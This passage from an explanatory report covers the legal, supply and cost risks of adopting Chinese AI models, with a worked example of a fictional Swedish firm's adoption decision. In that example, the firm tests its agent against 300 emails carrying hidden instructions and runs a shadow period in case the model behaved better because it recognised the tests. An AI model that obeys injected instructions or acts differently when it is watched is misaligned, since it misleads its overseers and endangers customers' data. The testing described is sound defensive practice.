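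The mildest proposal would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed it as a way to discourage their use without new restrictions, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters story from November. Reuters couldn't establish whether the idea was gaining support. For a company like Airbnb, the harm would be mostly to its reputation, but suppliers that don't know their base model would have to find out.

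S. 765 would require executive agencies to remove DeepSeek's app, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The DHS order already goes further for civilian agencies. Unless S. 765 passes first, it lapses on 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much broader bill in January 2025 that would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, with prison terms for offenders. It hasn't become law.

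In July, Washington had yet to decide whether to restrict open-weight Chinese models in the US, one of three open questions identified in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). Nearly 200 American startups have asked the government not to cut off Chinese open models, according to Chen and Li in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in publicising the appeal.

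The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, and Congress later created a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, is a closer precedent because it sold software. DHS ordered agencies to remove Kaspersky's products in September 2017, and the Commerce Department banned their sale to anyone in the US in June 2024, nearly seven years later. The Chinese drone maker DJI faced restrictions on the private market two years after a ban on federal purchases.

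If DeepSeek followed the same path, restrictions on private buyers would come between late 2027 and 2033. These cases can't show how likely that is, because wider restrictions followed in all of them. They do suggest that a ban would let existing users keep using the product. Owners of DJI drones could keep flying them, and people with Kaspersky's software could keep running it, although the updates stopped.

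A ban on free downloads would also be hard to defend in court. The emergency-powers law behind the Kaspersky ban exempts "informational materials", and judges relied on that exemption when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Whether model weights count as informational materials is untested.

There is perhaps a 25% chance that by the end of 2027 the US government restricts private dealings with at least one of the main labs beyond the current export rules, and perhaps a 5% chance that it bans private use of weights people have already downloaded. These are guesses, and a major cyberattack that used a Chinese model could quickly raise both probabilities.

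### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which is normally the lab. A company that builds a product on the model has lighter duties, unless it modifies the model enough to count as a provider itself. The European Commission's guidelines set that threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model, and Cursor's changes probably cross it.

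Chinese labs often don't publish their training compute. If the modifier can't find or estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed threshold of a third of 10^23 calculations (about 3.3 × 10^22) for an ordinary general-purpose model, and a third of 10^25 for one powerful enough to pose "systemic risk".

Suppose the shop in Lyon fine-tunes V4-Pro on 100,000 old customer conversations of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times. That is 300 million tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter per token, so the total is

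6 × 49 billion × 300 million ≈ 9 × 10^19

Even the lower threshold is nearly 400 times larger, so the shop doesn't become a provider. Almost no company that fine-tunes a model for its own use will become one.

Anyone who modifies a model enough to cross the threshold must provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, but only for the part they added. If the original model poses systemic risks, they must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks, which is a serious burden for a start-up.

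Under the guidelines, a company can also accidentally become a model's provider if it puts the model into a product in the EU after the lab has clearly excluded the EU from the model's market. MiniMax's licence for its H3 video model excludes the EU, so a company that used the model there without permission would breach the licence and take on the lab's duties.

The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It hasn't publicly used that power against a Chinese lab. If it did, European hosts would have to stop selling access to the model, so a European customer should ask its host for a contract clause covering that case.

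### Bans in other countries

Other governments have mostly copied the American approach of banning DeepSeek from official use. Australia ordered federal departments to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services in February 2025, citing security risks. Taiwan barred government agencies and critical infrastructure operators from using DeepSeek at about the same time, and the Czech government banned it from state administration that July.

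Italy's privacy order against DeepSeek goes further, but it applies only to DeepSeek, so it doesn't stop an Italian company from running V4-Pro on its own machines. Taiwan's rule is the most relevant to private suppliers, because a power company's software vendor may have to meet it too.

### China's rules

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator, if they offer the Chinese public an AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt services that aren't offered to the public in mainland China, so the Lyon shop doesn't need approval to use Qwen in France. It would need to consider registration if it opened its assistant to customers in Shanghai.

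Since September 2025, services in China have also had to label AI-generated content with a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. A foreign company that buys pictures or video from a Chinese service may receive files with these marks and should check for them before publishing.

No published Chinese rule stops labs from posting weights abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Beijing could do this through its existing catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence. It added recommendation algorithms to that catalogue in 2020, while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok.

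The House committees also give a reason to doubt that Beijing will use it broadly. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and cutting off foreign users would defeat that aim. Limits on a few models with strong hacking skills seem more likely than a general ban. A company that needs only a customer service assistant could manage with the models it can already download.

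Beijing has promised countermeasures against American restrictions several times. After the DHS order became public, the commerce ministry said it would take "all necessary measures" against actions that caused substantive harm (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). So far, China has retaliated outside AI. When the Pentagon expanded its list of Chinese military companies in June, China restricted exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, including the defence manufacturer Oshkosh Defense and the rare-earth miner MP Materials (Global Times, 2026, *China adds 10 US entities to export control list*). None of the ten is an AI lab, and the measure did not affect people who use Chinese models.

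### How a supplier can disappear

Labs can also let customers down without government involvement, most commonly by replacing a model. DeepSeek did this in September when it moved V4-Pro customers to V4.1-Flash.

Prices also rise and fall. In September 2025, DeepSeek raised the output price of its main chat model from $1.10 to $1.68 per million tokens, then cut it to $0.42 later that month with a new version. Z.ai's average price has doubled this year. Competition between hosts limits price increases on models with free licences, but limits them much less for Kimi K3, because Moonshot wants a share of the hosts' revenue.

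A lab might also stop publishing weights. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, and MiniMax hasn't yet released M4's. The record on explicit promises is good so far, as Moonshot published K3 and K3.1 Pro roughly when it said it would. Still, a company that starts on M4's API and plans to host the model later is relying on MiniMax's promise to release the weights, which depends on safety tests. It should budget for staying on the API or moving to another model.

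Financial weakness is harder to judge. MiniMax's loss in the first half of 2026 was two and a half times its revenue. If Z.ai kept spending at its first-half rate, the money it raised in July would last about five years. If its spending doubled every half-year, the money would last about 15 months, not counting revenue. The House committees say that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help the leading labs sustain their losses. If so, a sudden collapse is less likely, but the labs' survival depends partly on government policy.

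The slowest way to lose a supplier is for the lab to stay in business but stop improving its models. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because American labs had made distillation harder, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One source said new US limits on overseas computing could delay the release to early 2027 or later. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres.

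### What a downloaded copy protects against

| Event | Lab's API | Third-party host | Own copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab replaces the model | Customer has to switch | Host may keep the old version | No effect |
| Lab raises prices | Customer pays more | Depends on the licence and competition | No effect |
| Lab goes bankrupt | Service stops | Usually continues | No effect, but no new versions |
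| China limits foreign access | Service may stop | Old versions probably continue | No effect on versions already downloaded |
| US sanctions the lab | Americans have to stop | American hosts probably drop the model | Needs legal advice |
| Customer's contract bans Chinese AI | Banned | Banned | Banned |

A lab that withdraws a model can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 under a free licence in April 2024 and withdrew it almost immediately because they had skipped a required safety test, but copies stayed online.

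A company that runs its own copy of a model is still bound by rules on use, as the last row shows, and by the model's licence. For example, a product built on MiniMax M3 needs MiniMax's permission once it earns over $20 million a year. MiniMax could refuse, or it could go out of business, possibly leaving nobody to ask. MIT-licensed models such as V4-Pro don't require this permission.

Downloaded weights also become outdated. The model's performance stays the same, but the American frontier was rising by about 58 points a month on CAISI's scale up to April 2026. At that pace, a year's progress is about 700 points, which multiplies the odds of solving a given task by more than 50. A parcel assistant may never need that improvement, but a coding product would lose its customers without it. The model's knowledge of products and laws also isn't updated, and nobody fixes the model when attackers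 find a working jailbreak.

Even a company that uses a model through an API should download the model's files while they are available, because Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey an American order to remove them. Storing K3's 1.56 terabytes costs roughly $36 a month in ordinary cloud storage, although running the model costs far more.

### How American suppliers have cut off users

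American suppliers have cut off customers too. In June 2025, Anthropic gave less than a week's warning before sharply reducing access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based, so a European firm with a Chinese parent can lose access to Claude.

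Governments can interrupt American suppliers as well. Kitson (2026) reported in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* that a US export restriction forced Anthropic to halt its activities for two weeks in the early summer of 2026. Chen and Li describe it more narrowly, as a temporary curb on foreign access to the company's most advanced models. On either account, a business in Lyon could have suddenly lost access to its best model because of a US government decision.

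In February 2026, before DHS signed its order against DeepSeek, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using models from Anthropic, an American lab, after it refused to drop its limits on military use. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge suspended those measures in March. Anthropic could challenge them in court as a domestic company with strong constitutional claims, but DeepSeek would find that much harder.

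A private company that does no defence or government work is therefore less likely to lose access to an American model than to a Chinese one for legal reasons, but the risk isn't negligible, especially outside the United States. Customers of Claude, Gemini or GPT-6.2 can't keep a copy of the model. They can keep an open model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss or a Chinese one, as a fallback, but it helps only if they have already tested their product on it.

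## A worked example: deciding whether to adopt a Chinese model

Tallvik is a fictional company in Gothenburg that makes software for managing building inspections. Most of its customers are European town councils and property firms, but it also sells to two US state agencies and one federal civilian agency. It wants an agent to answer support emails and a coding assistant for its 30 developers. It is considering DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash for both because the model is cheap, has an MIT licence and is available from many hosts.

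The figures about Tallvik are assumptions, while the prices are real.

### What a finished task costs

The price per token is a poor way to compare models, because models use different numbers of tokens and fail at different rates. A failed attempt also costs money to run and to check. If a model succeeds with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average, so

cost per finished task = (c + h) / p

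where c is the cost of running one attempt and h is the cost of checking it. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a framework for comparing models economically, uses the same calculation without the checking and estimates p by running the model several times on each task. If a model never solves a task, the formula gives an infinite cost. In practice a person then does the work, so the cost of that person's time belongs in the comparison.

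An average success rate can hide unreliability. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compared the costs of 18 models that worked as agents on 507 business tasks, attempting each task 20 times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at $0.127, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at $0.131. The paper also divided each model's total cost by the number of tasks it completed in all 20 attempts. GPT-5.4 was cheapest by this measure, at $6.80 per task, which implies that it completed at most 39% of the tasks every time.

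In April 2026, CAISI compared the costs of DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so these figures leave out the cost of failures.

Part of the range comes from caching. An agent resends the whole conversation at every step, and providers charge much less for the part they have already processed. At the time, V4-Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input, $0.0145 for cached input and $3.48 for output. The same three prices for GPT-5.4 mini were $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50.

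Take an agent that works through 20 steps and sends 50,000 tokens at each on average, or a million in all. If 90% of them are cached and the agent writes 40,000 tokens, the task costs

- V4-Pro: 0.1 × $1.74 + 0.9 × $0.0145 + 0.04 × $3.48 ≈ $0.33
- GPT-5.4 mini: 0.1 × $0.75 + 0.9 × $0.075 + 0.04 × $4.50 ≈ $0.32

V4-Pro's low prices for cached input and output make up for its high price for uncached input if enough of the input is cached. It would cost 28% more than GPT-5.4 mini if 80% of the input were cached, but 25% less if 97% were.

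The same task at this autumn's prices gives a different picture:

| Model | New input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $0.78 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.69 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 | $0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak hours | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | $0.33 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $0.08 |
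| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.04 |

The Kimi prices come from Blanco's *Precios API modelos chinos IA 2026* (2026), and the Luna prices from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Terra prices come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026), and the DeepSeek prices from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* and Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026).

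Chinese models are no longer reliably cheaper than American ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs more than GPT-6.2 Sol on this task because Moonshot charges twice as much for cached text. The cheapest model in the table is American, although it is probably weaker than V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek halves its prices outside peak hours, but peak hours are 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, which covers most of a Swedish morning.

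DeepSeek's price advantage is greatest when nearly all the text is cached. In Franzen's example, an agent reads the same 500,000 tokens 100 times, which costs $0.15 on V4.1 Flash off-peak and $15 on Kimi K3. At current rates it would cost $5 on GPT-6.2 Sol and $0.50 on Luna.

The table also assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* puts V4.1 Flash's average cost at $0.26 per task in the company's index. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). V4.1 Flash therefore costs about a third as much per task, although its tokens cost less than a sixth as much. One reason is that it wrote 210 million tokens during the tests, while comparable open models typically write 140 million. The two costs date from different months, so the comparison is approximate.

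### Whether Tallvik needs the model

On 17 November, every model that offered the best score for its cost per task came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, according to Artificial Analysis. A buyer who cared only about score and cost on that index could therefore do at least as well with an American model. MiniMax's M4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 have come out since.

Tallvik has a different reason to want V4.1 Flash for the support agent. Several councils' contracts require Tallvik to keep residents' messages with European companies. That rules out OpenAI's API and DeepSeek's, but a European company can host an open-weight model. The model doesn't have to be Chinese, so Tallvik would stop considering V4.1 Flash if OpenAI's gpt-oss or another open model did the job as well.

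The coding assistant has no such restriction, so the case for using V4.1 Flash depends on price. The developers would give the assistant about 6,000 tasks a month like the one in the table. These would cost about $4,100 with GPT-6.2 Sol and about $500 with V4.1 Flash, so V4.1 Flash would save about $3,600 a month.

Most of that saving disappears if V4.1 Flash fails a little more often. A developer who costs $60 an hour and spends ten minutes checking each attempt adds $10 to it. If GPT-6.2 Sol succeeds 80% of the time, a finished task costs

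($0.69 + $10) / 0.80 ≈ $13.36

V4.1 Flash would have to succeed 75.5% of the time to match that. At a 70% success rate, each finished task would cost $14.40, even though the model costs an eighth as much to run.

A company could also use both models. Gartner, a consultancy, advises companies to give high-volume work to DeepSeek's V4-Flash and pass tasks to a stronger model after a set number of failures. With success rates of 70% for V4.1 Flash and 80% for GPT-6.2 Sol, this costs about 50 cents less per task than using Sol alone if automatic tests catch the failures, but about 70 cents more if developers have to find them.

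Tallvik's developers have good automated tests for about half of the code. A small saving is possible, so the coding assistant goes on to the next step.

### The access route and the cost of hardware

Tallvik could use DeepSeek's own API, a third-party host or its own rented machines.

Self-hosting is expensive for a small company. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) cites a test in which a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips ran Kimi K3 and processed about 4 million input tokens and 4 million output tokens an hour. At a rental price of $8.99 per chip per hour, a million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost about $17.70. Moonshot charges $18 for the same amount. A company that kept the server busy day and night would save almost nothing, and one that used it half the time would pay about twice Moonshot's price. A workload with a lot of repeated text would do better.

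V4.1 Flash is much smaller than K3. If DeepSeek compresses it as much as it compressed V4-Pro, its weights would take up about 310 gigabytes and would fit on two B300s with room to spare. A second pair would keep the agent running if the first failed. The four chips would cost about $26,000 a month.

Tallvik receives 10,000 support emails a month. For each one, the agent reads about 100,000 input tokens, 80% of them cached, and writes 3,000. At DeepSeek's peak prices that comes to about one cent per email, or $100 a month. The hardware for self-hosting costs about 260 times as much, and a longer lease would narrow that gap but not close it. Self-hosting therefore makes sense only if no acceptable host exists. Even then it might be worth paying for, since staff cost Tallvik $5 per email, or $50,000 a month.

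Many hosts offer the model, but they differ in price, speed and reliability. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price tracker, listed 31 of them in October. The host with the cheapest input charged $0.018 per million input tokens but $1.00 per million output tokens, and it produced only 23 tokens a second. Another ran a copy compressed to 8 bits per weight and was available 97.1% of the time, which would be about 21 hours of outages a month. Three of the cheapest hosts charged $0.01 to $0.015 per million tokens for cached input, more than DeepSeek charges even at peak.

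Marketplace prices also change. The input price of DeepSeek's April version of V4-Pro on OpenRouter changed on each of the six days to 4 December and ranged from $0.53 to $0.89, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). Tallvik wants a direct contract with a European host that fixes the price, the model version and the number of bits per weight. It would stop here if no host agreed to these terms and the hardware cost more than the staff time it saved.

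### Data and licence

The support agent reads names, addresses and sometimes complaints about neighbours, so the host has to sign a data processing contract, list its subcontractors and state how long it keeps prompts. Tallvik would refuse any host that lets staff outside the EU log in to the servers.

The coding assistant handles little personal data, but source code can contain passwords, and developers sometimes copy real customer records into their tests. DeepSeek's API terms don't exclude training on prompts, so Tallvik rules out DeepSeek's API for code as well and uses the same European host for both products. It therefore pays the host's price for cached text. If that price is $0.015, the coding task costs 9 cents instead of 8.

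Government customers may have their own requirements. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to seek contract terms that stop suppliers from training public AI models on agency data without consent. Tallvik can accept such a term only if its host accepts it too.

The MIT licence causes little trouble, since Tallvik only has to keep the copyright notice. The lack of an indemnity matters more for the coding assistant than for the support agent, because Tallvik sells the code. If a customer's contract required Tallvik to guarantee that the code infringed nobody's copyright, Tallvik would have to carry that risk itself. If it used an OpenAI model instead, OpenAI would cover part of the risk.

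### The acceptance test

Tallvik then tests the model on the company's own work. For the support agent, it takes closed emails from the past six months and removes the names. The mix matches what customers normally send, with extra cases where the right answer is to pass the email to a person. Each model works in a copy of the support system. Two employees grade the answers against a written definition of success without knowing which model wrote them.

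Tallvik's main comparison is with GPT-6.2 Sol, which it would buy if its contracts allowed it. Tallvik also runs gpt-oss, because it wouldn't need a Chinese model if an American open model did as well.

Before looking at any results, Tallvik decides how much worse than Sol the model may be. When the agent fails, an employee spends ten minutes on the email, which costs $5. A success rate five percentage points lower therefore costs $2,500 a month, and Tallvik decides that this is the most it will pay to keep the messages in Europe. The number of emails it needs is

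n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / m²

where m is the largest acceptable gap and d is the share of emails on which exactly one of the two models succeeds. The constants give a model that is really five points worse a 5% chance of passing, and one that is exactly as good as Sol an 80% chance. If d is 15%, the formula gives 371 emails, which Tallvik rounds up to 400. V4.1 Flash passes if it solves at most seven fewer than Sol.

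In this example, which uses invented scores, Sol solves 341, V4.1 Flash 336 and gpt-oss 318. V4.1 Flash passes and gpt-oss doesn't. Including the cost of emails that go to staff, V4.1 Flash costs 81 cents per email and Sol 82 cents.

Tallvik rejects the model, whatever its average score, if it ever shows one customer another's data or promises a refund that the company doesn't offer. Tallvik also sends the agent 300 emails with hidden instructions. If none works, the true success rate is probably below 1% but may not be zero, so Tallvik still limits the agent to the records of the customer who wrote in. The model then drafts replies to real emails for two weeks while staff send their own, in case it behaved better in the earlier tests because it recognised them as tests.

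Tallvik also runs each of the 400 emails five times. It uses the first run to decide whether the model passes, and the other four to see whether two customers with the same question would get different answers.

The coding assistant is harder to test. The break-even gap is 4.5 points, and the two models might disagree on a quarter of the tasks, so Tallvik would need about 760 tasks to rule out a gap that large. If developers checked every answer, that would take about 250 hours and cost $15,000, or four months of the saving. Tallvik uses 200 closed tasks instead, which can rule out only a gap of about nine points. It also runs a security scanner on all the code, and would reject a model that left more serious flaws than Sol. V4.1 Flash passes, but Tallvik still doesn't know whether it saves money.

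A pass applies only to the version tested, so Tallvik repeats the support test whenever the model version, the number of bits per weight, the host or its own instructions to the agent change. Grading 400 answers takes about 13 hours, or $400. Tallvik replaces 100 of the emails each time so that its instructions don't gradually become tuned to the test.

A model can change while its name stays the same. On 10 September, DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and redirected its name to V4.1 Flash, so customers who changed nothing got a different model. DeepSeek also planned to switch V4-Pro customers four days later, but Yotta Labs (2026) reports that the company dropped the plan before then.

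### Customer contracts

The coding assistant fails this check. The Homeland Security order on DeepSeek covers third-party products that suppliers developed using "DeepSeek implementations". Tallvik sells every customer the same program, so code written by V4.1 Flash would end up in the federal agency's copy. It isn't clear whether using a model as a coding tool counts, but Tallvik would have to argue the point with its customer's lawyers to save at most $3,600 a month.

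The order names only DeepSeek, so it wouldn't cover another Chinese model. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs more than Sol on a typical task. GLM-5.3 costs about half as much as Sol per token, on Blanco's mix of three input tokens to one output, so it might save $1,900 a month. But Tallvik hasn't tested GLM-5.3, and Washington might extend the ban. Tallvik would also probably have to drop the model if it ever sold to the Pentagon. It therefore buys GPT-6.2 Sol for its developers.

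Tallvik can still consider a Chinese model for the support agent because it can separate its customers. The system looks up the sender's account before any text reaches a model, and sends emails from the three American agencies to GPT-6.2 Sol. It keeps a log to prove this. Tallvik also asks the federal agency in writing whether the arrangement satisfies the contract. If the agency says no, or if its contract bans Chinese AI anywhere in the supplier's business, Tallvik can't use a Chinese model for the support agent either.

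Gartner recommends trying DeepSeek's V4 on internal, non-critical work first. That advice would have led Tallvik to start with its coding assistant, which was the wrong product. An internal tool can affect every customer through the code it writes, while a customer-facing agent can be limited to certain customers. Tallvik could have found the problem with the coding assistant in an afternoon by reading its contracts. A company with government customers should do this before it spends weeks on tests.

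### The exit plan

Tallvik adopts V4.1 Flash for the support agent on condition that it can switch to another model quickly, because suppliers sometimes change prices or withdraw models with little notice. DeepSeek (2026) announced new API prices on 13 August that took effect three days later. According to Blanco, V4-Flash's output price at peak rose from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens. Moonshot closed its K2 models to new users at the end of October and will retire them at the end of December.

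Losses on its API probably won't lead DeepSeek to raise prices. The API business had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, excluding research costs, according to a report that Zhou cites.

The company stores its own copy of the weights, which costs about $7 a month. Its contract with the host requires 90 days' notice before any change to the model or price. It also signs up with a second European host and sends it a few emails every week to make sure the connection works.

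One possible replacement is GLM-5.3-Flash, which has the same licence and would protect Tallvik if DeepSeek stopped improving its models. A wider ban on Chinese AI would rule out both models, so Tallvik also keeps gpt-oss ready. On the invented scores, switching to gpt-oss would send 18 more emails in every 400 to staff. This would cost an extra $2,250 a month, which Tallvik can afford while it looks for something better. Tallvik would not launch the agent if it couldn't switch models within a week.

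### Table of checks

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product need this model? | Cost per finished task, including checking, for this model and the best alternative | A model with fewer complications does as well for about the same money |
| Who runs it? | Name and country of the host, model version, bits per weight, availability, fixed price | The host can change the model or price without notice |
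| Where does the text go? | Data processing contract, list of subcontractors, how long prompts stay on the servers | Personal data or source code reaches a company that promises nothing about it |
| Does the licence allow this use? | Dated copy of the licence for the exact version | The lab hasn't given a permission that the licence requires |
| Are the files genuine? | Commit, hashes that match on two sites, a review of any code that comes with the weights | The hashes differ, or nobody has read the code |
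| Does it do the work? | About 400 of the company's own tasks, a comparison model, a pass mark set in advance | It misses the pass mark |
| Can outsiders misuse it? | At least 300 hijacking attempts, limits on the agent's tools, two weeks of drafts alongside staff | One successful attack could cause serious harm |
| Do customers allow it? | Their contracts, and written answers from government customers | A ban covers the product and the company can't separate the customers it protects |
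| Can the company leave? | Stored weights, a second host, a tested replacement, a notice period | Switching would take longer than the notice |
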